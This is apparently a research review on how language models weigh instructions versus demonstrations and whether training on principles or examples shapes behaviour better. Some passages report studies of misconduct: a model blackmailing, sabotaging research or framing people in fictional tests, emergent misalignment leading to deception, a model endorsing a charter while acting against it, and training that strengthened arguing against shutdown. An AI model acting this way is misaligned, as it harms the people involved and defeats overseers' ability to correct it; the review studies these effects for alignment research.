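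Records of real use are consistent with some decline in instruction-following over a conversation. *Decoding Human-LLM Collaboration in Coding* (2025) reports that, in coding conversations of more than four turns, 27% of the failures to follow an instruction occurred in the last fifth, compared with 16% in the first fifth. Earlier replies that ignored the instruction could be one cause, but requirements also accumulate as a conversation goes on, and users may give up after a failure, which would put more failures near the end.

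Earlier replies can strengthen an instruction too. In *Hy-MultiTurn* (2026), users mention a fact in passing, such as owning cats or having a shellfish allergy, and ask for a recommendation much later. Models did better when earlier replies had turned the fact into an explicit condition, for example by suggesting only plants that are safe for pets. The benefit disappeared when the researchers removed the content of those replies, even though the user's messages still contained the fact.

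## Why might instructions and demonstrations act differently inside a model?

An instruction usually appears in a prompt once, while each demonstration adds to the evidence from earlier ones. If a model treats both as clues to the task, enough contrary demonstrations should eventually outweigh the instruction. This account predicts that a model will follow an instruction for a while and then switch quickly, but some other results fit it badly. Experiments on models' internals suggest that instructions and demonstrations work through partly different components, and that a run of identical answers may also trigger simple copying.

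### Prompts as evidence about the task

*An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) explains in-context learning through the text that models train on. A short biography tends to give a name, then a nationality, then an occupation. A model predicts the next word better if it identifies the text as a biography, so training rewards inferring the type of document. A prompt such as "Albert Einstein was German, Mahatma Gandhi was Indian, Marie Curie was" allows the same inference, even though ordinary documents rarely put such sentences together.

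On this view, the model's prediction is a weighted average over the tasks that the prompt might represent:

P(answer | prompt) = Σ P(answer | task, prompt) × P(task | prompt)

As demonstrations accumulate, the weight P(task | prompt) concentrates on the task that fits them. Xie and colleagues proved that the predictions approach the best possible as long as each example gives more information about the task than the prompt's unnatural format obscures. They also proved that longer examples can reduce the error, because the inputs carry information too. This may explain why random labels did so little harm in Min and colleagues' experiments, where the inputs and the set of labels could still suggest the task.

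The proof assumes that the model has learned the statistics of its training text perfectly and that this text has a simple structure. Xie and colleagues tested the idea by training small models on artificial text with that structure, and the models learned tasks from prompts. The theory does not explain why larger models learned better from prompts than smaller ones, even when they predicted the training text no better.

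This theory covers only demonstrations, but it can easily include an instruction as the source of the starting odds. Suppose an instruction makes its own task 1,000 times as likely as a rival task, and each contrary demonstration is three times as likely under the rival. After *n* such demonstrations, the odds in favor of the instructed task are 1,000 / 3^*n* to 1.

| Contrary demonstrations | Odds for the instruction's task | Probability of that task (%) |
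|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 to 1 | 99.9 |
| 3 | 37 to 1 | 97.4 |
| 5 | 4.1 to 1 | 80.4 |
| 6 | 1.4 to 1 | 57.8 |
| 7 | 0.46 to 1 | 31.4 |
| 8 | 0.15 to 1 | 13.2 |
| 10 | 0.02 to 1 | 1.7 |

The rival task becomes more probable than the instructed one at the seventh demonstration. Every demonstration changes the odds by the same factor, but the first three barely change the instructed task's probability, and most of the fall comes between the fifth and the eighth. The switch happens after log(starting odds) / log(factor) demonstrations, here about 6.3. Because this number depends on the logarithm of the starting odds, an instruction ten times as strong would delay the switch only from the seventh demonstration to the ninth. Weaker demonstrations would delay it much more. If each were only 1.5 times as likely under the rival task as under the instructed one, the switch would come at the eighteenth.

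Tong, Zeng and Zhang (2026), in *Demonstrations, CoT, and Prompting*, proved a general version of this result. For a model that makes ideal use of the evidence, the influence of a single instruction shrinks exponentially as demonstrations accumulate, even if the instruction is wrong. They checked this on a 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, using addition problems with every plus sign replaced by a multiplication sign but the sums kept as answers. They measured how strongly the output would respond to small changes in the model's representation of the sign. This sensitivity started high and fell as the number of demonstrations rose towards 50. When the wrong sign varied from one demonstration to the next, the sensitivity rose instead.

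The theorem applies once there are enough demonstrations, but it does not give a number, so it does not conflict with the behavior of Llama 3.3 70B, which nearly always kept to a fixed phrase in Camassa and Shiller's longest conversations.

### How well does the account fit?

*Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* describes a closer test of the predicted curve. The researchers asked Llama 3.1 8B whether it would make certain statements, after up to 128 earlier answers typical of a particular personality or outlook. They also pushed the model toward or away from that outlook by steering, which means adding a vector (a list of numbers) to its internal activity. They modeled the log odds of an answer that fits the outlook as

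log odds = *b* + *a* × *m* + γ × *N*^(1−α)

where *b* represents the starting odds, *m* is the strength of the push and *N* is the number of earlier answers. After fitting the other numbers, they could predict the model's answers at steering strengths left out of the fit, with an average correlation of 0.98. They could also predict where the model would switch, with a correlation of 0.97. Steering shifted the switch in the way that a change in the starting odds would. They did not vary a written instruction, so the experiment supports the form of the account without showing that instructions act as starting odds.

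The exponent 1−α means that each new demonstration counts for less than the one before. In the worked example, setting α to 0.5 would move the tipping point from the seventh demonstration to the fortieth. The researchers included this discount because earlier work had found that models learn at this slower rate, though an ideal learner might also discount repeated examples if they were not independent.

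Even with the discount, the odds keep growing, so the model should eventually become almost certain. Kossen and colleagues instead found that confidence in flipped labels stopped rising before it reached its usual level. This may be because none of the tasks the model considers exactly matches the flipped task. If the nearest task it knew gave the flipped label only 90% of the time, its confidence would stop at 90%. Xie and colleagues' proof excludes this case by assuming that the model has learned the prompt's task. The explanation is hard to test, though, without independent evidence of which tasks a model considers.

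Mistakes among the demonstrations create a bigger problem for the account. Jiao and colleagues asked models to infer either an arithmetic operation from up to eight examples or the meanings of invented words, then corrupted one example. If each example changed the odds by a factor of three, seven good examples and one bad one would favor the correct rule by 729 to 1. Yet a single bad example lowered accuracy by an average of 16 percentage points across all their tests, and by as much as 58 points. The size of the drop depended on where the bad example appeared, although all the examples were equally informative. On the arithmetic task, when the bad example turned a correct answer into a wrong one, Qwen3-4B's wrong answer matched the corrupted operation 81% of the time, so the model was following the bad example rather than just becoming confused.

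This account can explain differences between models, perhaps too easily. A model that abandons an instruction after one contrary reply might have weak starting odds or give each reply great weight. A model that never abandons it might give the replies no weight, because its training taught it to treat an instruction as a command and its own earlier answers as irrelevant. Because both quantities can vary, the account can fit almost any single switch after the fact. *When Does Few-Shot Prompting Help?* (2026) uses the account to predict that better-trained models should gain less from demonstrations, and its results agree. But stronger models also have less room to improve, so this is weak support.

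Nguyen and colleagues found one way training could set how much a model initially relies on instructions. They trained small networks from scratch on numerical problems, each with a description of its rule, and 90% of the descriptions were right. The networks learned to give a description about 88% of full weight, and kept doing so in a test where every description was right. As a result, they gained only 60% as much from the descriptions as an ideal learner would have. Commercial models might likewise rely on instructions according to how often instructions were reliable in their training, but this experiment did not test them.

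Nguyen and colleagues also tested how well existing models weigh a statement against evidence. They repeated their test of estimating an average, but warned the models that the precise sentence about the average had a 10% chance of being wrong. The warning reduced the sentence's value to an ideal learner from about 35 extra numbers to 5.0. The sentence would be worth only 0.3 extra numbers to a learner that kept 90% trust in it whatever the numbers showed. GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.6 matched the ideal learner with reasoning, but without it the sentence was worth only about 1 extra number to them. Both models can therefore weigh evidence in nearly the way the account describes, but mainly when they reason first.

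### Copying what came before

A language model processes text in layers. Each layer contains attention heads, which gather information from earlier tokens. At every token, the heads add their results to a running total, a long vector that the model eventually uses to predict the next token.

Researchers at Anthropic described a kind of attention head, called an induction head, that continues repeated sequences. It works together with a head in an earlier layer:

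1. The earlier head records, at each position, which token came just before.
2. The induction head looks for a position whose record matches the current token.
3. It then raises the probability of the token at that position.

If "Marie Curie" appears in a text and "Marie" comes up again, an induction head can raise the probability of "Curie" without any knowledge of who she was. If every reply in a conversation has been "EU", the marker that opens the model's turn has always come just before "EU", so the same process would favor "EU" again. When the replies vary, so does the word after the marker, and copying gives no consistent answer. This explanation fits Camassa and Shiller's suspicion that copying weakens instructions to repeat a fixed phrase, but they measured only the replies, so the link to induction heads remains a guess.

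Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, studied how the balance between copying a pattern and doing a task changes during training. They tested checkpoints, copies of a model saved at intervals, with prompts like this:

```
Q: 15 - 14 = ?  A: 1
Q: 40 - 38 = ?  A: 2
Q: 2 + 1 = ?    A: 3
Q: 31 - 22 = ?  A:
```

A model that does the arithmetic answers 9, while one that continues the sequence of answers gives 4. The real prompts had 32 demonstrations. The 32-billion-parameter OLMo 3 base model scored 81% after training on 2.17 trillion tokens, 0% after 2.19 trillion and 81.7% after 2.21 trillion. Its scores on ordinary tests were stable throughout training. Wen and colleagues saw similar swings with flipped labels and with demonstrations that all had the same answer. Smaller models more often stuck with the simpler pattern.

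These swings do not seem to be random noise from one training step to the next. A single further step barely changed a checkpoint's answers, and averaging five checkpoints reduced the swings without removing them. The swings also don't reflect a single change across the whole model, since the correlation between checkpoints' results on two sets of film reviews with flipped labels was only 0.43.

The Bayesian account may explain such sharp changes. The demonstrations fit both readings, but small differences in how well each reading explains an example can accumulate. If each example favored arithmetic by a factor of 1.1, then 32 examples would favor it by about 21 to 1. If later training made each example favor the other reading by the same factor, the odds would become 21 to 1 against arithmetic. A small change in the weight of each example would therefore reduce the probability of the arithmetic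 reading from about 95% to 5%.

Wen and colleagues propose that circuits for copying and circuits for doing the task compete for limited capacity, and that recent training data determines which prevail. In a small experiment, they continued training a checkpoint on data chosen to encourage either copying or arithmetic, and the model came to show the intended behavior consistently. This is causal evidence that the data matters, but the researchers inferred the competing circuits from the model's behavior and did not measure them inside the model.

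In their experiment with corrupted examples, Jiao and colleagues trained simple classifiers, called probes, to detect each rule from the model's internal activity. After one corrupted example, they found signs of both the correct and the corrupted rule in the middle layers. A probe can show that information is present, but not that the model uses it, so they also disabled a few attention heads that focused too much on particular positions or shifted the answer toward the corrupted rule. Performance improved by more than 10%, so those heads had been causing some of the errors.

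### A signal that carries the task

Copying cannot explain how a model gives the capital of Egypt after seeing the capitals of Japan and Chile, because the answer is not in the prompt. Todd and colleagues showed in 2024 that some attention heads produce a signal for the task itself, which they named a function vector. Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025), in *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, explain how to extract one:

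1. Run the model on many prompts with demonstrations of a task, and average each head's output at the last token.
2. Shuffle the answers in the demonstrations so that they no longer show the task.
3. Replace one head's output with its average from the first step, and measure how much the probability of the right answer rises. Repeat this for every head.
4. Take the heads with the largest effects, usually 20, and add up their averages. The sum is the function vector.

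The researchers then add the vector to the running total while the model processes a different prompt. If the prompt contains only "Egypt" and the model now answers "Cairo", this is causal evidence that the vector supplied the task, because nothing else has changed.

Davidson and colleagues adapted the method to test whether instructions produce the same signal. They replaced the demonstrations with short written instructions for about 50 simple tasks, and the shuffled answers with text that had no information about the task, such as Wikipedia passages or instructions for other tasks. Adding the resulting vectors to prompts without instructions raised accuracy from below 20% to above 50% in the best models.

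The two methods mostly selected different heads. In the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2, the top 20 heads for instructions and the top 20 for demonstrations shared seven. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, they shared four. Both counts were the same before and after instruction tuning. Two random sets of 20 from the larger model's 1,024 heads would share 0.4 on average, so the overlap is small but well above chance.

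Adding the instruction and demonstration vectors at once usually worked better than adding either alone, which suggests that they carry different information. But in some models, adding the same vector twice worked about as well as adding both, so part of the benefit came from steering the model more strongly, though Davidson and colleagues did not establish how much.

They also paired the heads selected using one kind of prompt with the activity produced by the other. Heads selected using instructions usually carried the demonstration signal better than heads selected using demonstrations carried the instruction signal. They take this to suggest that models process instructions partly through heads that play a minor role in learning from demonstrations.

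The two abilities also seem to develop at different stages of training. Vectors from demonstrations worked in every version of OLMo 2, including the base model. Vectors from instructions worked less well in the base model, but improved after ordinary instruction tuning and again after training on preferences. A final stage of reinforcement learning added little. The last two stages had similar effects in Camassa and Shiller's test of a later OLMo model. Adding an instruction vector from a tuned model to its base version sometimes let the base model do the task almost as well as the tuned one.

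All of these models were small, and the tasks had very short answers. None of the prompts contained an instruction that conflicted with the demonstrations, so the results do not show which one a model would follow. Function vectors also fail in some settings. In *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (2025), they worked mainly when taken from the colon just before an answer, and the researchers could not get them to work in Gemma 3. *Label Words as Local Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2024) reports that a similar vector worked on a test of knowledge but left accuracy near chance on a categorization task.

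### Is part of the signal shared?

*Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* used a different method and found much more overlap. The researchers translated each attention head's output into the words it most promoted. In Llama 3.1 8B, some heads promoted words that describe the task instead of the answer. One head promoted "cities" both for the instruction-like prompt "The capital city of Japan is" and for a prompt containing only pairs such as "England: London". On average, instructions and examples shared 73% of such heads.

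The criterion was loose, since a head counted if at least one of the ten words it promoted most described the task in at least 10% of the prompts. Overlap also doesn't show that the heads affect the model's answers. To test this, the researchers took the heads' average activity from prompts that described the task or gave examples, and inserted it into prompts with neither, such as "Japan:". Activity from either kind of prompt raised accuracy by a similar amount, while activity from a related task did not. The effect accounted for between 10% and 90% of performance, depending on the task.

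These heads were also more active when the prompt had more demonstrations, and for 14 of the 17 tasks their activity rose with accuracy. This is only a correlation, since adding demonstrations changes many other things in the model. Amplifying the activity directly is a better test, and it corrected some of the model's wrong answers.

The two studies mostly identified different heads, so both can be right. An instruction and a set of examples might activate the same description of a task but rely on different heads to carry it out. Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026), in *Causality ≠ Invariance*, give further reason to think so. They compared function vectors with what they call concept vectors, which they built from heads whose activity was similar for the same concept whether the prompt was in English, another language or multiple-choice form. In each of the four models they tested,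 the top 20 heads for the two kinds of vector had at most four in common.

In one test, they gave Llama 3.1 70B three pairs of opposites, then two English words with their French translations, and then "salty". Without intervention, the model gave a 49% probability to the beginning of the French translation and 2% to "sweet". They then added a vector for opposites, taken from prompts in one of three formats. The table shows which continuation rose most in probability, and by how many percentage points.

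| Format of the original prompts | Function vector | Concept vector |
|---|---|---|
| English word pairs | "sweet", +56 | "sweet", +49 |
| French word pairs | Start of a French opposite, +31 | "sweet", +54 |
| Multiple choice | Opening bracket, +53 | "sweet", +35 |

The function vector encoded the format and language of the original prompts as well as the task, so some of the difference that Davidson and colleagues found between instructions and demonstrations may come from prompt layout rather than separate representations of the task. The concept vector was more consistent but generally had a weaker effect when the format stayed the same. The heads that represent a concept most consistently are not necessarily those that most influence the answer.

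### Doing a task and stating it

If a model represents a task in words, it might be able to write out the rule it has learned from demonstrations. Honovich, Shaham and colleagues (2022), in *Instruction Induction*, tested this on 24 tasks, such as forming plurals and making a sentence more formal. They showed a model five pairs of inputs and outputs, told it that a friend had produced the outputs by following an instruction, and asked it to complete the sentence "The instruction was". They scored each answer by giving it to the largest InstructGPT model as an instruction, without demonstrations, and checking how well that model did the task.

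Instructions written by people scored 66.4 on average, compared with 43.6 for those written by the largest InstructGPT and 6.5 for those written by GPT-3. Smaller instruction-tuned models did about as badly as GPT-3. Yet when the models only had to continue the pattern after five demonstrations, accuracy could reach 80% or more on most of the tasks. A model can therefore do a task from examples without being able to state the task on request.

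GPT-3 may have scored low partly because it often didn't answer the question. Instead, it continued the story with phrases such as "The friend's output was:", as a base model might. InstructGPT tried to answer, but its instructions were sometimes wrong. One of its instructions for opposites was "Reverse the input", and one for plurals was to add an "s" to every word. The test also favored InstructGPT because InstructGPT was the model that carried out the instructions.

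The heads that describe tasks suggest that a model may represent more about a task than its output states. When Llama 3.1 8B processed "dog: dogs; shoe: shoes; mouse:", one head favored the word "multiple", although the prompt did not mention plurals. The researchers showed that such heads help the model do a task, but they did not test whether the model uses them when asked to state the rule.

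## What do prompting results suggest about training on principles or examples?

Prompting results give developers a reason to try training models on stated principles, but they are a poor guide to how well this will work. In the few direct tests, models learned much more from examples of good behavior when the examples came with reasons. Training on principles without examples has worked less well. In the comparison that came closest to using equal amounts of data, models learned a rule less well when descriptions of it replaced worked examples.

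### The inference from prompts to training

Developers can specify behavior in training in much the same two ways that users can in a prompt. They can train a model on examples, such as conversations in which an assistant refuses to falsify a report, or on principles, which are general statements of how an assistant should behave and why. Anthropic, for instance, sets out the principles for its Claude models in a document it calls a constitution.

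The argument for training on principles extends results from prompting. Models often follow a written rule in a prompt when demonstrations contradict it, and a sentence can resolve ambiguities that the demonstrations leave. If training data works like a very long prompt, stated principles should guide a model better than examples in training too.

Models don't always follow instructions over demonstrations. In programming, the most capable models followed the tests instead of the written requirements, and in conversations a few contrary replies often overrode an instruction. These experiments also show only which source a model obeys when the two conflict, whereas a developer with consistent training data wants to know which source teaches the model more. A model could give written rules priority and still learn more from examples.

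### What examples leave open

The case for principles is strongest when the examples fit more than one rule. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, invented a world in which AI dispatchers assign crews to trading runs. A dispatcher could pick the cheapest crew, or it could follow a charter that never mentions cost and favors the qualified crew with the fewest runs that year. Both policies led to the same choice in all 8,192 training examples, so more examples of this kind would not have shown which policy the dispatcher was following.

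Before this stage, the researchers had trained copies of GLM-4.5-Air, a base model with about 110 billion parameters, on 190 million tokens of documents. One copy's documents described dispatchers who follow the charter, and another's described dispatchers who maximize profit. On new cases where the two policies disagreed, the first copy chose the charter's crew 90% of the time and the second chose the cheapest crew 92% of the time. Text about a motive can therefore settle what training examples leave open, as an instruction can in a prompt. But the documents also contained worked cases, so the experiment did not test principles alone.

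The effect was fragile. When the researchers replaced 164 of the examples (2%) with cases in which the dispatcher took the cheapest crew against the charter, the first model's rate of following the charter fell from 90% to 13%. In the mirror-image test, the second model's rate of choosing the cheapest crew fell from 92% to 46%. These drops are less surprising given that the other 8,028 examples contained no evidence about the motive. The first model's behavior in conversation is more worrying. It still explained and endorsed the charter about as readily as before, so a developer who tested it only by asking about its values would have missed the change.

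Examples can also teach more than the developer intended. Models fine-tuned on a narrow kind of misbehavior, such as writing insecure code, may start to deceive users and give harmful advice in unrelated areas, an effect known as emergent misalignment. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, saw this when they trained a model at OpenAI to give bad medical advice. Its score fell by 0.35 on a health benchmark, as expected, but also by 0.36 and 0.46 on two alignment tests unrelated to health. Afonin and colleagues (2025) reported that narrow examples of misbehavior can have a similar broad effect when they appear only in the prompt. In both settings, the model seems to infer something about what kind of assistant it is, as well as how to do the task.

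Instructions can limit this spread. Jagadeesh and colleagues describe earlier work on "inoculation prompting", in which researchers train models on prompts that include an instruction to misbehave. The models then misbehave less often when the instruction is absent, presumably because the instruction gives them a different explanation for the bad examples. This is some of the best evidence that the prompting results carry over to training, since adding a sentence changed what models learned from the same kind of examples.

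But good behavior can spread from narrow training too. Jagadeesh and colleagues used reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own answers and a grader rewards the better ones. They replaced 5% of the ordinary training data with health conversations and rewarded traits such as honesty and caution. The resulting model did better on 17 of 19 tests outside health than a model given the same amount of training on ordinary data alone, and its average gain across all 19 was 11.3 percentage points. In a related run on conversations from many fields, rewarding general helpfulness instead of the traits brought no significant improvement.

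The grader used written criteria for each trait, so principles shaped this training. But no model in the experiment was trained on the principles themselves, so the results do not show whether that would have worked better or worse. They do show that narrow training can improve a model's behavior broadly even if the developer never states a principle to it.

### In the prompt or in the weights

An instruction in the prompt can directly influence every token of the answer, while a principle from training can do so only if it has changed the weights in a way that matters for the question. *When Thoughts Become Memory* (2026) describes this difference mathematically, with the prompt used afresh for each query and fine-tuning treated as one fixed change that has to serve every query. It also shows that fine-tuning *P* parameters, each stored in *b* bits, can store at most *bP* bits of information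 about the new data. A few pages of principles take up far less than that, so getting the model to apply them is harder than storing them.

Models may also draw different conclusions from the same examples depending on where they appear. Chan, Dasgupta and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers generalize differently from information stored in context vs weights*, tested this with items that have two features:

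| First feature | Second feature | Label |
|---|---|---|
| A | X | star |
| A | W | star |
| B | W | circle |
| B | X | ? |

The first feature alone accounts for all three labels, so a learner that looks for the simplest rule will label the last item a circle. A learner that compares whole items will find that item equally similar to the first (which shares X) and the third (which shares B), and will choose each label half the time.

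Small networks trained from scratch always applied the rule when they had learned the labeled items through training, but relied on similarity when the items appeared only in the context. This counts against using prompting results to infer what training would do, because a model that fails to extract a rule from demonstrations in a prompt might still extract it from the same examples in training.

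The contrast may be smaller in real language models. When the features were color and shape words and the labels were nonsense words, a 70-billion-parameter language model partly followed the rule from the prompt alone. A 7-billion-parameter model did so less, and a 1-billion-parameter model hardly at all. Chan and colleagues suggest that large models learn to generalize by rules because language is full of rule-like patterns. They did not train the language models on the same items, so their results don't compare prompting with training for the kind of model people use. They also tested only examples, never a written rule, and the simplest rule that fits a set of examples is not always the one the developer meant.

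Statements are a separate matter. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, gave Gemini 1.5 Flash the same invented facts in two ways. They either fine-tuned the model on a set of documents or put the documents in its prompt, though for the largest sets they used only an eighth of the documents in the prompt. They then asked questions that required some inference:

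- **Reversals.** The documents introduced fictional celebrities by name and then described them, and the model had to pick the name that fitted a description. It was almost always right with the documents in the prompt and almost always wrong after fine-tuning, when it preferred names that had followed a description in the training data.
- **Syllogisms.** From "All glon are yomp" and "All troff are glon", the model had to conclude that all troff are yomp. Fine-tuning led to better results than guessing, but the prompt worked much better.
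- **A web of related facts.** With 110 invented categories of animals and objects, the prompt still had an advantage, but a smaller one. When the documents gave only a category's parent and the model had to infer everything else about it, the prompt hardly helped.
- **A new procedure.** The model had to learn a made-up counterpart of differentiation from worked examples. The prompt was better when there were few examples, and fine-tuning improved as their number grew.

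If principles behave like these facts, a model could apply one correctly when it is in the prompt but fail to apply it after training, especially when a situation connects to the principle in an unfamiliar way. The evidence comes from one family of models, tested without reasoning, and much of it uses nonsense words. Prompting also doesn't always work better, since a smaller version of Gemini did worse with the documents in its prompt than after fine-tuning on some of the questions.

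Lampinen and colleagues also reduced the gap by having a model read the documents in its prompt and write rephrasings and inferences, which they added to the training data. Fine-tuning on this larger set often matched or beat putting the documents in the prompt. A model can therefore use documents in its prompt to produce better training data, even though training on the documents directly works less well than prompting with them.

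### Examples of following instructions

Instructions in prompts work as well as they do largely because developers have trained models on examples of following them. How a model responds to an instruction also reflects its other training. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, kept to phrases that fitted its values far longer than to phrases that opposed them. So comparing instructions with demonstrations in a tuned model does not separate the effect of words from the effect of examples, because training examples have already shaped much of how the model responds to instructions.

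Cook, Sapora and colleagues (2025), in *Programming by Backprop*, separated the two parts. They wanted a model to learn a short arithmetic program by training on its source code, and then to run it on new inputs without seeing the code again. The training had two stages:

1. The model trained on the code of 100 programs, together with about 30 worked examples of running each.
2. It then trained on the code of 100 new programs, with no examples.

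After both stages, the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 gave the right output for the new programs 37% of the time. After either stage alone, it did poorly or failed completely. The model had already been tuned to follow instructions in prompts, but that was not enough to make it act on instructions it had seen only in training.

After the first stage, training on the code of one program taught the model about as much as training on up to 100 examples of running it. The comparison was deliberately unequal, to find how many examples one instruction can replace. The result also depends on the roughly 3,000 examples in the first stage, although the same first stage serves all later programs. Even then, the model ran programs less reliably than when it had the code in its prompt. Code also worked better than ordinary-language descriptions of the same programs, which is discouraging for principles about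 conduct, since few of them can be written as code.

In another test, Cook and colleagues taught GPT-4o ciphers that shift letters along the alphabet. When the examples overrepresented certain shifts, the model did worse on the others. Training on code for the ciphers made its performance more even, and combining the code with the lopsided examples worked best. The code corrected the bias in the examples, which still gave the model practice in applying the code.

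### Examples with reasons

The best-known direct evidence comes from Anthropic. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, tested Claude Sonnet 4 in fictional situations where it could pursue its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing a person for a crime. It did so 22% of the time on average. They then trained it on several sets of conversations:

| Training data | Size (tokens) | Misconduct afterwards (%) |
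|---|---|---|
| Similar situations, in which the assistant avoids misconduct | 30 million | 15 |
| Similar situations, with more reasoning about ethics in the responses | 30 million | about 3 |
| The same, on a larger scale | 85 million | about 1 |
| Thoughtful advice to users who face a dilemma of their own | 3 million | about 1 |

To get responses with more ethical reasoning, the researchers added an instruction to the prompt, such as to be open and respect established rules. They removed the instruction before training, so the model learned only from the responses. The results were similar when they cut each set to 8,000 conversations.

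This comparison used equal amounts of data, but both sets consisted of examples in which the assistant behaved well, so it doesn't compare principles with examples. The sets differed in how much the assistant explained itself. The added instructions may also have improved the responses in other ways, so the explanations might not fully account for the better result.

The advice conversations are stronger evidence that the model learned something general. In these, the user has the dilemma and the assistant only gives advice, yet the training reduced misconduct when the model itself was acting. Most of the benefit depended on having Claude rewrite each response with the relevant part of the constitution in its prompt. Without the rewriting, the rate of misconduct was 19%. As in Lampinen and colleagues' experiment, the model applied written material in a prompt, and its output then became training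 data.

Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs that behave well. In the best case, this lowered the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%, although none of the stories was about blackmail. They did not compare this with training on an equal amount of example conversations. Instead, they compared two formats for the same principles by rewriting the documents as conversations with the same content. The documents taught the facts of the constitution better, but the difference was smaller on open questions about values. Their impression is that principles can work better than demonstrations alone, and they think that doing both works best.

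de la Fuente and Conmy (2026), in *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, tested the value of reasons on a much simpler behavior. They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on math solutions with the final answer in a box, then asked it questions about other subjects. It boxed 10.3% of its answers. When every training response also began with a sentence saying that the assistant always boxes its final answer, the figure rose to 94.5%.

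The math examples were the same, so this comes close to an equal-data test of adding a stated rule to examples. In a control, the added sentence stated only that the question was one of a larger set, and the model still boxed 62.5% of its answers. With other irrelevant sentences, the rate fell as low as 21.5%. The rule clearly helped, but much of the improvement may have had little to do with its content. The researchers have no explanation for this.

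The added sentence also states a policy without giving a reason for it. A model that writes this sentence at the start of an answer has in effect given itself an instruction, and starting the model's answer with the sentence increased boxing. But this can't fully explain why the training worked, because it still worked well when the sentence appeared at varying points in the response.

De la Fuente and Conmy ran two further tests with full explanations. Models learned concern for animals more strongly from responses that explained that concern than from responses that gave the same advice for ordinary practical reasons. The same was true of arguing against being shut down, so explanations can evidently strengthen behaviors that developers don't want as well as ones they do.

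### Descriptions or worked cases

Baines and colleagues ran the test that comes closest to comparing principles with examples on equal data. Their charter had seven clauses, and this time the examples in the final stage of training followed the charter but illustrated only five of the clauses. Every model learned those five. Training on the documents raised how often the models followed the other two from 19% to 53% in GLM-4.5-Air and from 26% to 37% in the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3.

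Those documents included worked cases of the two clauses. When the researchers replaced the worked cases with the same number of tokens of general description, such as accounts of dispatchers who respect the clause, the gain shrank in both models. They report that it fell "by a factor of" 0.73 in GLM and 0.35 in Gemma, which could mean either the share lost or the share that remained, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

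This result favors examples, but it is narrow. The clauses are arbitrary rules about crews, closer to office procedure than to ethics, and a model might learn more from a description of honesty, which it has already read about many times. The researchers also ran most conditions only once. However, a result from a second invented setting also favors examples. After training on documents about a fictional version of Python, models followed the rules that had no examples less often as they trained on examples of the other rules.

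Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Alignment midtraining for animals*, appear to have found the opposite. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model scored 77% on a test of compassion for animals after training on documents, compared with 40% after training on questions and answers. But the documents contained 5.12 million relevant tokens, about 27 times the 0.19 million in the answers. The documents also portrayed concern for animals as a normal part of competent work and avoided saying that the model should care about animals, so they taught an association more than a principle.

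The advantage of the documents disappeared after training on 5,000 unrelated examples. Kutasov and colleagues, by contrast, found that the benefits of their documents survived reinforcement learning aimed at harmlessness. But when Baines and colleagues replaced example responses with reinforcement learning, the influence of the charter documents on a Gemma 4 model fell from 34 percentage points to 8. The reward was consistent with both policies, so it gave the model no reason to prefer the charter. A version of the model that reasoned before answering sometimes quoted the charter and then picked the cheapest crew anyway.

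### Training models to apply new principles

Developers can also avoid the problem of recall by keeping the principles in the prompt and training the model to use them. In *Alignment with Reflect-Reasoning*, Bell, Zhang and colleagues (2026) train a model to draft a response, check it against a list of principles in the prompt and revise it if necessary. The model first learns this routine from examples written mostly by a larger model. Reinforcement learning then rewards revisions that a language-model judge prefers to the draft. The principles come from a pool of 125 and change from prompt to prompt, so the model can't succeed by memorizing one set.

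The researchers tested five models, with 7 to 32 billion parameters, on principles absent from training. The judge preferred the trained model's responses in 82.5% to 94.7% of comparisons with the original model, which had the same principles in its prompt. When the original model was explicitly prompted to criticize and revise its draft, the judge preferred the trained model's responses in 66.8% to 86.9% of comparisons. In a smaller check, a majority of human raters preferred the trained model's response in 85% of comparisons, and the judge preferred it in 91%.

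Part of the gain came from revising more often. When Bell and colleagues counted only the cases in which both methods revised the draft, two of the five models no longer had an advantage clearly above chance. The trained models' final responses were also about twice as long on average, but their win rates changed little when the researchers limited the comparison to responses of similar or shorter length.

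This study did not train a model on examples of good responses without principles, so it does not compare the two on equal data. The closest comparison is with Constitutional AI, an earlier method that trains a model to follow a fixed set of principles. On unfamiliar principles, the new method won 77% of comparisons with the Constitutional AI model, even when that model also had the principles in its prompt. The new method's win rate fell to 59% on financial questions.
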